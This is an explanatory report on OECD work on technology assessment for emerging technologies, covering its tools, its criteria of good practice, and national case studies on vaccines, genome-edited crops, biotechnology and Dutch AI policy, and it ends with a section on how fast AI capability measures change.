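# OECD work on technology assessment and strategic intelligence for emerging technologies

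## The OECD working party, its tools and its 2023 paper

Technology assessment (TA) is the practice of studying how a new technology may affect society, the economy, the environment and the law, and reporting the results to the people who must decide about it. Parliaments and governments have run TA offices since the 1970s. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental organisation in Paris whose member countries compare and coordinate their policies, promotes TA as one of several ways for governments to learn about a technology early enough to influence it. Much of this work comes from a small part of the OECD, the Working Party on Biotechnology, Nanotechnology and Converging Technologies (BNCT). "Converging" refers to the merging of separate fields, such as biology and artificial intelligence, so that knowing one field is no longer enough to judge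 the result.

The OECD says that more than 200 committees and working groups of national delegates do most of its work, supported by a permanent Secretariat. BNCT is one of four bodies under the Committee for Scientific and Technological Policy. The OECD describes BNCT's job as analysing policy, bringing interested parties together and making proposals to policymakers. According to the OECD's *Participation Plan* (2025), some countries outside the OECD, including China and India, also take part. Delegates to the parent committee often come from ministries of research and innovation, so BNCT's advice goes first to officials who fund and steer research, and less directly to regulators.

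BNCT's papers do not bind any government. Even in its flagship *Science, Technology and Innovation Outlook*, which BNCT's parent committee approved, the OECD (2023) warns that the opinions in the volume need not reflect the official views of member countries. The OECD's governing Council can adopt a stronger instrument, the Recommendation, which is not legally binding but which members commit themselves politically to following. The Council adopted one on neurotechnology in 2019, and BNCT has been drafting another on emerging biotechnologies, which Sarliève and García, two OECD analysts, expected by the end of 2026. The 2023 paper on technology assessment has no such standing, so its influence depends on how useful officials find it.

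### The Collingridge dilemma and strategic intelligence

This work responds to the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can still change its course, but they don't know what it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing course is expensive. For example, chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons around 1930 as a safe replacement for the toxic gases in refrigerators, when nobody had reason to worry about the ozone layer. By the time scientists warned in 1974 that these chemicals could damage it, the makers of refrigerators, foams and spray cans depended on them, and phasing them out took an international treaty.

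*Emerging technology governance* (2023), Chapter 6 of the OECD's Outlook, presents the early half of the dilemma as a risk that acting early will constrain a technology too much, whereas Collingridge's main concern was ignorance. This small difference helps explain why the OECD, which worries about stifling innovation as well as about harm, looks for ways to learn sooner but is slower to recommend early regulation.

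The OECD wants governments to acquire "strategic intelligence", meaning usable knowledge that helps policymakers understand the effects of science and technology and how both may develop. The usual alternative is risk assessment based on evidence of harm. Douglas Robinson, who leads this work at the OECD, pointed out in *Strategic Intelligence Activities at the OECD* (2023) that such assessment is impossible when a technology has only just emerged, because the data do not exist yet. The OECD accepts that predicting a technology's path is very hard and perhaps impossible, so it explores several possible paths to help governments have options ready.

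The term "strategic intelligence" is loosely defined. In the 2023 talk, Robinson included six activities, among them trend analysis and technological forecasting. A year later, *Contribution by OECD* (Robinson, 2024), a statement to a United Nations commission, left out both and added horizon scanning and "advanced indicators", but TA and foresight are on every list.

### Five tools

In July 2025 the OECD published *Strategic intelligence tools for emerging technology governance*, an introduction for officials who had never used such tools. Robinson and Doherty (2025) argued in it that new technologies can damage the environment, public trust and democratic values if governments fail to anticipate their effects. They proposed anticipatory governance, which means steering a technology while people are still developing it. SwissCore's *Governance of Emerging Technologies*, a summary from the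 Swiss research liaison office in Brussels, describes the five tools that Robinson and Doherty chose for this purpose.

| Tool | Question it answers | What it produces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Horizon scanning | What early signs are there of developments that may matter later? | A set of signals, with the opportunities or threats each might bring |
| Strategic foresight | How differently could things turn out, and would a given policy cope? | Several scenarios, and a policy that holds up across them |
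| Expert-driven TA | What could this technology do, and what would follow for society? | An evidence-based account of its challenges and opportunities |
| Participatory TA | What do citizens and affected groups want from it or fear from it? | Arguments and judgements from outside the expert community |
| Text mining | What patterns run through the research papers and patents of a field? | Data on who is working on what, for an analyst to interpret |

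Suppose a health ministry wants to prepare for a new kind of brain implant. It might have first heard of the implant through a horizon scan. In a foresight exercise, the ministry would assume the implant exists and consider what would happen if it became cheap, if employers started to want it, or if it never worked well enough to leave the clinic. In an expert-driven assessment, neuroscientists, lawyers and economists would judge the likely effects, and they might well consult patients. In a participatory assessment, patients and other citizens would do some of the judging. The two forms of TA therefore differ in whose judgement goes into the result, though the distinction can be unclear in practice because experts usually consult somebody.

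Robinson and Doherty also matched the tools to three phases of policymaking. According to SwissCore, they rate all five as highly relevant in the first phase, when officials are still working out what a policy should achieve. That rating is little help to an official who can afford only one tool. In the second phase, when officials explore approaches and design the policy, they rate foresight and both forms of TA as particularly relevant, and scanning and text mining as of little use. This makes sense, because scanning and text mining identify developments but do not assess them. In the third phase, when the policy is in force and needs monitoring, all five are relevant again, especially participatory TA and text mining.

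The case for text mining is the weakest of the five for very young technologies. Text mining can only find what has already been published, and a new field has produced few papers. Patent offices also normally don't publish applications until about eighteen months after filing. SwissCore nevertheless presents text mining as especially valuable at this stage, when there is no settled trend to follow, and an automated search may find a young field faster than a human reader would.

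### How technology assessment developed

The United States Congress created its Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to give legislators unbiased information about the possible effects of new technologies. Nielsen and Klüve date the first European proposals for technology assessment (TA) to 1973, but the member states of the European Community resisted a common office, and a central unit for assessment and foresight did not appear until 1992. From the early 1980s, national parliaments in Denmark, France and elsewhere set up their own institutions, as did the European Parliament. The Netherlands followed in 1986 with what is now the Rathenau Instituut. Congress stopped funding its office in 1995, according to a history of the field by the International Association for Impact Assessment (IAIA). The European offices modelled on it survived, and more parliaments created such bodies through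 the 1990s and 2000s. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, later began doing its own technology assessments.

Over the same decades, many practitioners began to involve citizens and interest groups as well as experts. They held that technology and society shape each other, so assessments should consider values. The OECD endorses this change but also reports criticisms that participatory exercises fail to influence decisions, lack the support of mainstream science policy and still leave out some kinds of knowledge. The first criticism is the most serious for the OECD, which defines strategic intelligence by its usefulness.

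### How the OECD made the 2023 paper

Robinson wrote the OECD's *Technology assessment for emerging technology*, published in April 2023, with David Winickoff and Laura Kreiling. They started from the premise that governments now have to make technology policy quickly, under high uncertainty and sometimes during public controversy, and that technology assessment must change to serve them.

The paper grew out of a working group of BNCT delegates and TA practitioners. Robinson reports that its steering group met about every three weeks for 18 months and held a one-and-a-half-day workshop in Vienna in June 2022. The group considered four questions: why countries carry out TA, what new needs are changing it, what makes an assessment robust and trustworthy, and where TA fits in the wider governance of technology.

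While the group was at work, BNCT held a conference in December 2021 that raised expectations further. The OECD's record of the event, *Technology in and for society* (2023), lists an assessment method for the whole OECD among its ideas for future work. The working party's 2023 paper contains principles and examples, which are much looser than a common method. The conference record also describes a difficulty that recurs in everything the group later wrote. Problems such as climate change require fast action, but the faster governments act, the more likely they are to disrupt people's lives.

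The evidence consists of nine case studies, which the OECD's *Nine Technology Assessment Case Studies* (2023) prints in full as an annex. Three come from the United States, two from the Netherlands, and one each from Austria, Portugal, South Korea and the European Parliament. They range from a national conversation about editing the DNA of human embryos to a study of vaccine technologies. The contributors followed a common set of questions, including one on how the assessment was linked to decisions.

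The OECD chose the cases for their variety and did not try to compare them systematically, so the cases cannot show that one method works better than another. The contributors were practitioners describing TA in their own countries, and often in their own institutes. They know details that an outside evaluator would miss, but they are not the best judges of whether their work changed anything.

### Three purposes and three pressures

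Chapter 6 of the Outlook carries the argument in short form. The OECD sorts the reasons for doing TA into three groups, which can overlap:

- Informing decision makers. Assessors gather scattered and uncertain information about a field such as quantum computing or synthetic biology and turn it into something an official can use.
- Deliberation. Assessors bring different groups together to find out what they hope for and fear. This suits controversial technologies, where the dispute is partly about values and more data will not end it.
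- Building agendas. Here TA helps a country decide what research and industry to support. Portugal's science ministry, for example, commissioned 15 research and innovation agendas, and the one on manufacturing asked researchers and companies to look for opportunities and challenges up to 2030.

An advisory committee at the US National Institutes of Health scans for new technologies, discusses them with outsiders and advises the director on priorities.

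Agenda-building differs from the other exercises because the OECD openly connects it with national competitiveness, and the companies that help write a research agenda may later receive money under it. These companies often know the technology best, but unlike a disinterested assessor, they may gain from the result. Readers of an assessment therefore need to know which kind of exercise produced it.

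The OECD then names three pressures on TA, one of which is convergence. When a product combines biology, software and electronics, no single discipline is enough to predict its effects, so assessors need a wider range of expertise than before.

Technology assessment also has to adapt to "mission-oriented" policy, in which a government sets a goal for society, such as cleaner transport, and directs research towards it. Assessing one technology is too narrow for this, so assessors have to look at a whole portfolio of technologies and at how they might change supply chains, industries and the systems around them. The OECD sees a related move towards assessments that start from a problem, and cites American studies on using less fresh water in power plants and Dutch studies on deepfakes, realistic fake recordings made with AI.

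Crises are the remaining pressure. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments made decisions for whole populations while the science was still unsettled. In such a crisis, assessors have to deliver in close to real time and consider the effects of scaling up a technology very fast, as well as the effects of the technology itself.

Convergence and missions make each assessment broader, while crises leave less time for it. The OECD asks how to balance an assessment's speed against its depth and breadth, but does not answer the question.

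### Eight criteria of good practice

The group lists eight criteria for a robust assessment. The Austrian contributors set them out in a table in the OECD's annex and used them to evaluate their own project, NanoTrust, which has studied the safety of nanomaterials since 2007.

1. Fit for purpose. The process should match its goal. A public dialogue is a poor way to survey technical trends, and an expert report is a poor way to learn what the public thinks.
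2. Legitimate and trustworthy. The assessor should act as an honest broker, stay independent and admit to any position of its own on what ought to happen.
3. Clear in scope. Readers should know whether the subject is one technology, a supply chain or a whole system such as transport.
4. Smart and inclusive in participation. Assessors should decide deliberately whom to include and how, given their money, staff, subject and time.
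5. Interdisciplinary. The effects of converging technologies cross the borders between fields, so the team's knowledge must too.
6. Explicit about values and biases. This covers the participants' assumptions and the assessors' own.
7. Anticipatory. The assessment should handle uncertainty well and state how far ahead it looks, whether about five years, ten, or fifteen and more.
8. Usable. The result needs a clear message in digestible form, has to arrive in time, and should have an evident connection to a decision.

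The OECD lists only five criteria in the Outlook chapter. Legitimacy, interdisciplinarity and anticipation have no entries of their own, although traces of them appear in the others and anticipation is a theme of the whole chapter. In the entry on usability, which is also thinner, the OECD advises assessors to consider their audience and how much it can absorb, but doesn't mention finishing on time or linking the assessment to a decision. The list therefore doesn't explicitly require assessors to be independent or timely, and an assessment that is neither can meet every other criterion and still be of no use.

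The full list has a different weakness: its items can conflict. The clearest case is participation and timely delivery, which the annex partly acknowledges by noting that assessors who are short of time may have to limit whom they include. For example, a ministry might have to take a position on a gene-editing bill in eight weeks. Recruiting a varied group of citizens, briefing them, holding several meetings and writing up the results could easily take six months, which would be too late for the bill. In eight weeks the assessors could interview a dozen specialists and produce a readable report that the ministry could use, but it would draw on a narrower range of people.

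The criteria are not ranked, so they do not settle the matter. The assessment's purpose should probably decide it. An assessment meant to inform can go ahead with few participants, provided that it openly lists who was missing. A deliberative assessment needs citizens to serve the purpose the ministry ordered it for, so if they can't take part, the honest course is to tell the ministry that eight weeks is too short. NanoTrust's work is meant to inform. Its staff describe the Austrian system as expert-driven, and the general public mostly receives information from it.

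NanoTrust's staff also proposed two criteria of their own: stability over many years, and direct work inside official commissions and committees. The first is easy to accept, but the other creates a second conflict because it is harder to reconcile with independence. Assessors who sit on a commission bring knowledge close to the decision, but they also share responsibility for the commission's goals and results. NanoTrust met a version of this problem when it was advising a research programme on its calls for proposals while also competing for the programme's grants, and it gave up the grants.

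None of the eight criteria covers how a government should use an assessment once it has one. In September 2023 Robinson reported that the steering group still saw connecting TA results with their use in policy as a challenge, and thought an international forum might help. The group also saw a need for an international hub to combine forward-looking work from different countries. The OECD was then still exploring how such a hub would fit with existing networks, including the one that links Europe's parliamentary TA offices.

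## National assessments of vaccines, genome editing and biotechnology

Whether anyone uses an assessment depends partly on who ordered it and when they needed it. Of the nine cases in the OECD's annex, one grew out of a law on the COVID-19 pandemic, a parliamentary panel ordered another when new legislation was expected, and South Korea wrote a third into a law promoting the field being assessed.

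### Vaccine development in the United States

The CARES Act, the relief law that Congress passed in March 2020, requires the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) to report regularly on the federal response to COVID-19. As part of that reporting, GAO began a technology assessment in June 2020 and published it as *Vaccine Development* on 16 November 2021. GAO sent the report to nine congressional committees, whose staff it had briefed before publication.

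GAO's handbook for technology assessments divides the work into four phases. During initiation, the vaccine team looked for people to consult in government, universities and industry, and chose to study vaccine research, testing, manufacturing and economics. In the design phase, it searched seven years of literature, interviewed specialists and limited the study mainly to the United States, leaving out distribution. During "message development", the team drafted its findings and had to convince colleagues at a formal meeting that the evidence supported them. In the final phase, external review, the Department of Defense had no comments on the draft, while the health department and nine outside experts sent technical comments.

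The team also held a three-day meeting in January 2021 with the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government on science. GAO had the final say over whom to invite and what to discuss. Some of the 22 experts who attended had ties to companies, government or research funders, so GAO checked for conflicts of interest and concluded that these ties had not biased the report.

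The GAO report covers 16 technologies and approaches. One is reverse vaccinology, in which researchers use computers to search a pathogen's genetic code for the parts most likely to provoke an immune response, instead of growing the pathogen first. Reverse vaccinology and earlier research on related coronaviruses helped researchers begin testing mRNA vaccines, which carry genetic instructions into the body's cells, within 90 days of the release of the COVID-19 virus's genetic code. After the SARS and MERS outbreaks, vaccine candidates took about 25 and 22 months to reach the same stage, though officials at the US drug regulator attributed part of the difference to funding and to the pathogens themselves. GAO also included short descriptions of the technologies in appendices.

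GAO collected 19 possible policy options from the literature, the interviews and the expert meeting. It dropped those that repeated others, were not feasible or fell outside the scope, which left nine. GAO sets out what each might achieve and what might go wrong, but does not recommend any of them. For example, government and industry could keep factories ready for a surge by making prototype vaccines against high-priority pathogens, so that production could start sooner in an emergency. But this would take money from other efforts, the stocks would expire, and the next pandemic might come from a different pathogen.

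The report appeared eleven months after the first COVID-19 vaccines received emergency authorisation in December 2020, too late to help officials decide that year which vaccine projects to support. But GAO was also writing for future epidemics, and taking longer allowed it to include what developers had learned from COVID-19. It also had faster products for the emergency. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2020), a short brief on COVID-19 vaccines, came out in May 2020, before work on the long report had started.

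This reply is mostly convincing, but advice on preparedness needs readers who still care after the emergency has passed. For example, GAO reports that investment in a SARS vaccine lapsed after the cases stopped. One expert who had developed a candidate told GAO that an early trial and a stockpile could have sped up work on COVID-19.

There is little evidence on whether anyone acted on the nine options. The case study explains how GAO supports Congress but does not name any decision that resulted from the report. GAO tracks whether agencies carry out its formal recommendations, but policy options are not recommendations. Federal policy has since turned away from mRNA vaccines, one of the technologies GAO considered promising. In August 2025 the health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million.

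### Genome-edited crops in the European Parliament

Genome editing changes an organism's DNA at chosen points, often with a tool called CRISPR-Cas9. In 2018 the European Court of Justice ruled that edited crops fall under the EU's strict directive on genetically modified organisms (GMOs). By April 2021 the European Commission had concluded, in a study requested by member states, that the GMO legislation was no longer fit for purpose. With a new law in prospect, the European Parliament's technology assessment panel, STOA, wanted an account of people's hopes and fears about edited crops. The Parliament's Scientific Foresight Unit produced one with the Danish Board of Technology, a foundation with long experience of involving citizens. The case study gives no exact dates, but the exercise followed a public event in March 2021 and was over by the end of 2022.

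The unit saved time by borrowing four hypothetical options from a 2019 report by the Rathenau Instituut, the Dutch TA body:

1. Leave the GMO directive as it is.
2. Exempt edited crops that contain no foreign DNA.
3. Match the risk assessment to the extent of the genetic change.
4. Judge each application by its social and ethical value.

An online survey asked participants for arguments for and against each option. The unit recruited them by choosing a core group from farming, industry, research, environmental organisations and consumer bodies, and asking each member to nominate three peers closely involved in the field. It sent 52 invitations and received 40 responses, 15 from the core group and 25 from nominees. People tend to nominate people they know, so this "snowball" method can repeat the core group's blind spots. The unit examined overlaps between nominations to reduce that bias,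 but its account doesn't show how well this worked.

Only the core group was invited to the online workshop that followed. By then the unit had condensed the survey answers into four documents, one for each option. Four mixed groups each worked on all four documents in turn. Their task was to agree on the wording of the arguments, including arguments they rejected, rather than to persuade one another. For instance, a seed breeder and an environmental campaigner could both approve a sentence explaining why some consumers want labels on edited food, even if only the campaigner wanted the labels.

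The final report therefore contains no verdict. It groups the arguments by topic and by the parliamentary committee that would deal with them. The concerns include traceability, consumers' freedom of choice, liability and the effect on European competitiveness. Staying neutral made sense for this audience, since the Parliament had objected to every proposed authorisation of genetically modified food and feed in its 2014–2019 term, and an assessment that took sides would probably have lost many readers. But a list of arguments can make a poorly supported fear look as solid as a well-supported one. Some participants sent extensive scientific references, which the organisers found hard to summarise for the workshop.

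People's objections to genome editing depend on the rules that would apply, so asking for arguments about it in general mixes different positions together. Someone may accept an edited wheat that regulators have checked but oppose the same wheat unchecked. Working through four sets of rules separated these positions.

In July 2023 the European Commission proposed dividing edited plants into two categories. Plants with limited changes that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding would be exempt from most GMO rules, while the others would remain subject to them. The Parliament backed a version of this in February 2024 by 307 votes to 263, and its negotiators reached a provisional deal with the member states in December 2025, which both sides then had to approve formally. The deal is closest to a blend of the second and third options. It also has an element of the fourth,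 because it excludes herbicide-tolerant plants from the lightly regulated category on the basis of the crop's purpose. Seeds of the lightly regulated plants need a special label but food made from the plants does not, so lawmakers gave limited weight to concerns about consumer choice.

The exercise was timely, because members of the Parliament had the report more than a year before they voted. It is less clear whether the report influenced them, because the four options were already public and the Commission had its own study and consultation to draw on.

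### Biotechnology in South Korea

A 2001 framework law required the South Korean government to carry out TA. According to Jiyoung Suh, a researcher at the Science and Technology Policy Institute (STEPI), writing in the OECD's annex, campaigners began to press for laws on bioethics and GMOs after the birth of Dolly, the cloned sheep. The government wanted to promote the same technologies and hoped that TA would increase public acceptance of them. Several other ministries later added assessment clauses to their own laws, but Suh reports that most either use them to find out which regulations need changing or do not carry out assessments regularly.

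In 2021 the legislature added a separate duty to assess biotechnology. The duty is in Article 10 of the Biotechnology Support Act, in the December 2021 text from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2021), and Suh describes its target as major biotechnologies likely to have a large social and economic impact. This duty to examine biotechnology critically is part of a law that dates from 1983 and, as Kim, Yoo and colleagues explain in *Revision of Biotechnology Support Act for Accelerating the Bioeconomy*, provides the legal basis for promoting the field.

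STEPI drew up the plan for carrying this out, with a full assessment every two years. Analysts would first review the literature and survey the public to see where citizens' views differ from those of experts and industry. They would then hold workshops and run a Delphi survey, in which experts answer several rounds of questions and see one another's answers in between. The results would go to government advisory bodies, the National Assembly and the public, and the public's reactions would inform the next assessment. In the years between, experts would write short profiles of promising biotechnologies to help choose the next subject. South Korea has no institute that specialises in TA, so research institutes would do the assessments and a policy centre under the science ministry would coordinate the work.

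Suh is unusually critical of the tradition that this plan inherits. In the official definition of TA, technology drives change and society adapts to it. Under this definition, an assessment succeeds if it warns of harm early and proposes countermeasures, and citizens have no part in deciding how the technology develops. The government does consult citizens. In June 2020, for example, the ministry announced a citizens' forum on medical treatment tailored to a patient's genes and lifestyle, according to Hwang's *'Precision Medicine' Technology Impact Assessment*, but the ministry had already chosen the subject.

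Suh's second criticism concerns independence. The agencies that carry out assessments work closely with the ministries whose policies they assess, and officials have ample opportunity to influence a study's subject and direction. The same concern arose over the first assessment under the 2001 law, in which a committee of 15 studied the merging of nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology in 2003. According to a news report on Kookmin University's website, the responsible agency, part of the science ministry, had planned to present the results in December 2003 but held no public hearing until April 2004. The agency and the ministry attributed the delay to insufficient results. Some committee members suspected the government of stalling because the findings were partly negative, and participants at the hearing complained that the assessment had softened the criticism and concentrated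 on market prospects.

Suh also sees an advantage in this closeness, because a ministry that runs an assessment can quickly change a policy or start a project in response. Yet STEPI's plan again puts a body under the science ministry at the centre. Suh asks for enough money and staff to protect independence, which would help with stability but would not stop a ministry from avoiding an awkward subject. STEPI also has an interest in the plan, which lists it as a possible member of the assessment group.

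The last complaint is that assessments can come too late, because the 2001 law makes every technology a candidate and choosing a subject takes time. A process limited to biotechnology should choose faster, but a full assessment every two years is still slow for a field in which, according to Suh, AI is speeding up research. Only the short profiles could cover new developments sooner.

STEPI planned to choose a subject in 2022 and run a pilot in 2023, but it is unclear whether the pilot took place. Meanwhile, a government law on synthetic biology, the design and engineering of biological systems, took effect on 23 April 2026. The Korea Times (2026) describes its aim as moving research into commercial use faster, with safety oversight as one component. The ministry presents the law as the formal version of a strategy from December 2023. The new assessments were supposed to inform decisions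 of this kind, but there is no clear link between them and the law.

### The DNA-dialogue and NanoTrust

In the Netherlands, eleven organisations began a project in 2018 on whether doctors should ever edit the DNA of human embryos that will grow into children, who would pass the changes on to their descendants. Over two years the organisers held 27 moderated dialogues, some for a general audience and others for groups such as patients, schoolchildren and people with limited literacy. They used short animated films set in 2039 to start discussion and added a representative survey. The health minister, whose ministry had helped fund the project, received the report in January 2021. The coalition government of 2017 had agreed not to change the law on embryos until after a public dialogue, partly because a liberal and a Christian party in the coalition disagreed about medical ethics. Some saw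 this as a way to postpone a decision. When the Rathenau Instituut's staff wrote the case study, the official evaluation of the law had included the results, but the formal political debate on changing the law had not begun.

The technology ministry was the only funder of NanoTrust, Austria's long-running project on the safety of nanomaterials, for its first six years. Other ministries and Austria's main workplace insurer joined later, which made the project more stable and less dependent on a ministry whose job is to promote innovation. Its staff renegotiate their contract every three years. They had also pressed for a national programme of nanosafety research, and after 2015 they gave up its grants so that they could advise it. The head of NanoTrust also chairs a commission that advises the health minister, and avoids decisive votes there to remain neutral.

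### Does participation change decisions?

The DNA-dialogue supports the criticism that participatory TA seldom affects decisions. Organisers spend years on it and citizens give up their time, but politicians can then ignore the results or use the process as a reason to wait. The Rathenau Instituut answers that influence builds up slowly. It had argued in earlier publications that the debate on embryo editing was too narrowly about medical risks, and it believes that these publications helped to broaden the debate and probably contributed to the ministry's decision to fund the dialogues. The institute admits that the causes are hard to establish. Its account is plausible, but it describes an effect on the discussion, and the law did not change.

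Expert-driven assessments, like participatory ones, often have no documented effect. GAO consulted specialists, followed a careful procedure and briefed nine committees, but no decision is known to have resulted. The clearest effects among these five cases come from NanoTrust, which hardly involves the public. Its staff helped to put the disposal of nanomaterials on Austria's research agenda and proposed a permanent working group on worker safety, which they then joined. They could do this because they were present when officials planned the work. Access to decision makers therefore seems to matter more than public participation. The objection that public dialogue can be used to delay decisions is harder to answer. Politicians can use an expert study in the same way, but a promise to listen to the public first is more difficult to criticise. Organisers of a public dialogue therefore have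 good reason to ask in advance for a date by which the government will respond.

### How far the nine cases can be trusted

These comparisons can only be tentative, because the OECD selected the cases for variety. The vaccine and crop studies differ in subject, country, client and method, so nobody can attribute a difference in their influence to any one of these. Many contributors were also judging their own institutions' work. For example, two employees of the unit that managed the crop study wrote it, and they judged it successful while acknowledging that its products had "not yet come to fruition". Suh's chapter is more critical, but much of it describes a system that did not exist yet.

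Most contributors to these five cases describe how assessments reach decision makers, such as through a briefing, a report handed to a minister or a seat on a commission, but say much less about decisions that the assessments changed. None of the nine cases describes an assessment that plainly failed, although officials setting up a TA office would probably learn a good deal from one.

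## The Dutch assessments of artificial intelligence

The Rathenau Instituut also contributed the only one of the nine cases that is about artificial intelligence (AI), which gives a longer record for judging the institute's claim that influence builds up slowly. Petra Verhoef of the institute wrote the case, which the OECD annex calls "Value-Directed Artificial Intelligence", with input from two colleagues. It covers roughly five years of studies, briefs and events, some planned in advance and some responding to the news. The institute aimed to persuade Dutch and European policymakers to build a system of rules and supervision that would keep AI in line with public values.

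### From a Senate motion to a parliamentary committee

On 23 September 2014 a motion in the Dutch Senate asked the government to invite the institute to study whether the country needed a committee to advise on the ethics of digitalisation. Members of parliament suspected that digital technology was eroding public values and human rights. The institute replied in early 2017 with *Urgent Upgrade*, which covers digital technology in general, including AI. The report lists the values at stake as privacy, autonomy, safety and security, control over technology, human dignity, equality and the balance of power. The institute concluded that existing rules and institutions did not protect these values well enough. It proposed a working group across ministries, an agreement on what companies, government and civil society would each commit to, and regular debates in both houses of parliament.

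In summer 2018 the cabinet presented its first National Digitalisation Strategy, and the Rathenau Instituut published *Directed Digitalisation*, a review of what the Netherlands had done between January 2017 and June 2018. The review found more awareness but little coordination. According to the institute's web summary, also titled *Directed digitalisation*, facial recognition, virtual reality and the effects of digital technology on health had not reached the political agenda. The institute also wanted stronger regulators. It was good practice for the institute to check after 18 months what had become of its advice, although this meant that it was judging its own influence.

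AI became a separate subject in 2019, when the Rathenau Instituut published the article *This is how we put AI into practice based on European values* (2019) ahead of a national digital summit on 21 March. The article distinguishes rule-based AI, which follows programmed "if this, then that" instructions, from machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data. Public debate was mostly about machine learning, but a simple set of rules can also do harm if an agency uses it to make decisions about people. The article therefore discusses whole "AI systems", as well as who has the knowledge needed to make decisions and who determines who has it.

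Around the same time, the institute catalogued the ethics codes, declarations and guidelines on AI that various organisations had signed. It thought each was important but found that they did not fit together. It advised against producing more and wanted the government to connect public values with innovation policy and apply them in practical experiments. This advice was sensible, because a company can sign a code without changing its products.

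In 2020 the European Commission consulted the public on a white paper about regulating AI. The institute sent seven recommendations, including linking excellent research with responsible innovation and allowing for local differences, especially in the public sector. It also asked the Commission to consider how AI could help reach social goals, as well as how to protect values from it. The Commission received more than 1,200 responses, so it would be hard to trace any part of the EU's 2024 AI Act to the institute's response.

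A study of parliaments produced the most concrete result. In 2019 the Dutch House of Representatives set up a Temporary Committee on the Digital Future, which asked the institute how the House could deal with digitalisation better. The institute looked at how parliaments in ten countries worked and recommended, among other things, a standing Committee for Digital Affairs. The House adopted this recommendation in October 2020 and set up the committee in 2021. In May 2021 the institute sent the new committee a list of issues that needed attention in eight areas, including news, education, health care and energy.

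### Testing the claim of influence

The committee is better evidence of influence than anything in the five cases above, because there is a written recommendation, a decision to adopt it and a date. But the House had already created a temporary committee and asked for the study, so many of its members probably wanted a lasting arrangement, and the institute may have determined what form it took.

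Verhoef's other claims are inferences. Verhoef writes that *Urgent Upgrade* started a debate on digitalisation "like never before in the Netherlands". But in 2018 the Cambridge Analytica scandal, over the misuse of Facebook users' data in political campaigns, and the EU's new data protection law put digital rights in the news internationally. Verhoef also reports a beneficial effect on policies for AI in health and justice, but doesn't name a policy that changed. The ministries may well use the institute's reports often, as Verhoef writes, but that doesn't show that the reports changed their decisions.

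The new committee continued to turn to the institute. In September 2025 it proposed a study of whether the algorithms that recommend posts and videos could be used to interfere in elections. The House approved the request on 30 September, as recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Stemming brief Verzoek aan het Rathenau Instituut inzake een onderzoek naar algoritmen* (2025). According to the Rathenau Instituut's annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026), the first findings reached parliament after the general election that October, but the House had requested the study only weeks before the election. In December 2025 a state secretary replied in writing to another study that the House had requested, on online tracking, and promised to take the institute's concerns seriously. Parliament clearly asks for this work and ministers read it, but the promise did not amount to a change of policy.

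The series also raises a question about the institute's independence. The education ministry funds the institute, which sets its own work programme. An evaluation covering 2012 to 2016, available from the Rathenau Instituut (2023), praised it for impartiality and described its studies as balanced and free of recommendations. The AI series, which began just after that period, makes many recommendations. Recommendations have an advantage over neutral policy options because anyone can check whether the government followed them. But the institute recommended a parliamentary committee, supplied its first agenda and now receives requests from it, so it has an interest in the committee's success. The institute seems willing to displease a client. In 2025 the Dutch intelligence service commissioned a study of future digital developments, and in it the institute recommended that lawmakers limit the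 use of new data sources.

### The childcare benefits affair

The Dutch government violated the principles of equality and control over technology while the institute was writing about them. Between 2013 and 2019, the government wrongly accused an estimated 26,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. According to the OECD annex, the accusations came from algorithms that used demographic variables such as a migrant background. Many families had to repay large sums and were ruined. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021, and later that year the institute advised the Senate on the use of algorithms in government decisions.

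The accusations began before the Senate's motion, so no study in the series could have prevented the first of them. *Urgent Upgrade* appeared in time to help later families and described the right kind of danger, but officials could not learn from its list of values which computer system was discriminating against whom. To find that out, assessors would have needed to examine which variables the tax authority's system used, what staff did when it flagged a family, and how parents could object. The authority did not publish this information. The institute had the same problem in its 2025 election study, which reported that outsiders could hardly establish coordinated interference without internal data from platforms such as Facebook and TikTok. The institute could only advise members of parliament to ask the companies to publish their own evaluations.

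Better information might not have been enough to stop the wrongful accusations, which continued after the National Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, published a critical report in August 2017 on the authority's treatment of 232 families. Algorithms were also only part of the cause. Officials and courts read the law so strictly that parents could lose a whole year's benefit over a small mistake. Of the institute's proposals, the 2018 call for stronger regulators probably had the best chance of helping, since a regulator with enough staff can demand records and order an agency to stop.

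### How quickly an AI assessment ages

The benefits affair lasted for years, so a slow study could still have been useful before it ended. The abilities of AI systems change much faster. METR, a research organisation, measures them by a "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for tasks that an AI system completes on half its attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the time horizon on largely software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, an AI study that took 17 months, as GAO's vaccine study did, would span 17 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 4.7 doublings, or about a 26-fold increase. If the best systems could complete one-hour tasks when the study began, they could complete 26-hour tasks by the time the report came out.

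This is an illustration, and the factor of 26 is uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error of up to 10% in the doubling time, in either direction, would put the factor between about 20 and 38. The time horizons were less certain than the trend.

A system with a 26 times longer horizon is not 26 times as capable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR acknowledges in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) do substantially worse when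 evaluators judge the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that the trend misrepresents real work. He compared horizons extrapolated from METR's measure, at an 80% success rate, with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own internal use of AI, and found the extrapolations 33 and 41 times too long. This is a serious objection to forecasting AI's effect on jobs from the METR trend, but it matters less here because a description of what AI can do would become outdated during a 17-month study even if progress were several times slower.

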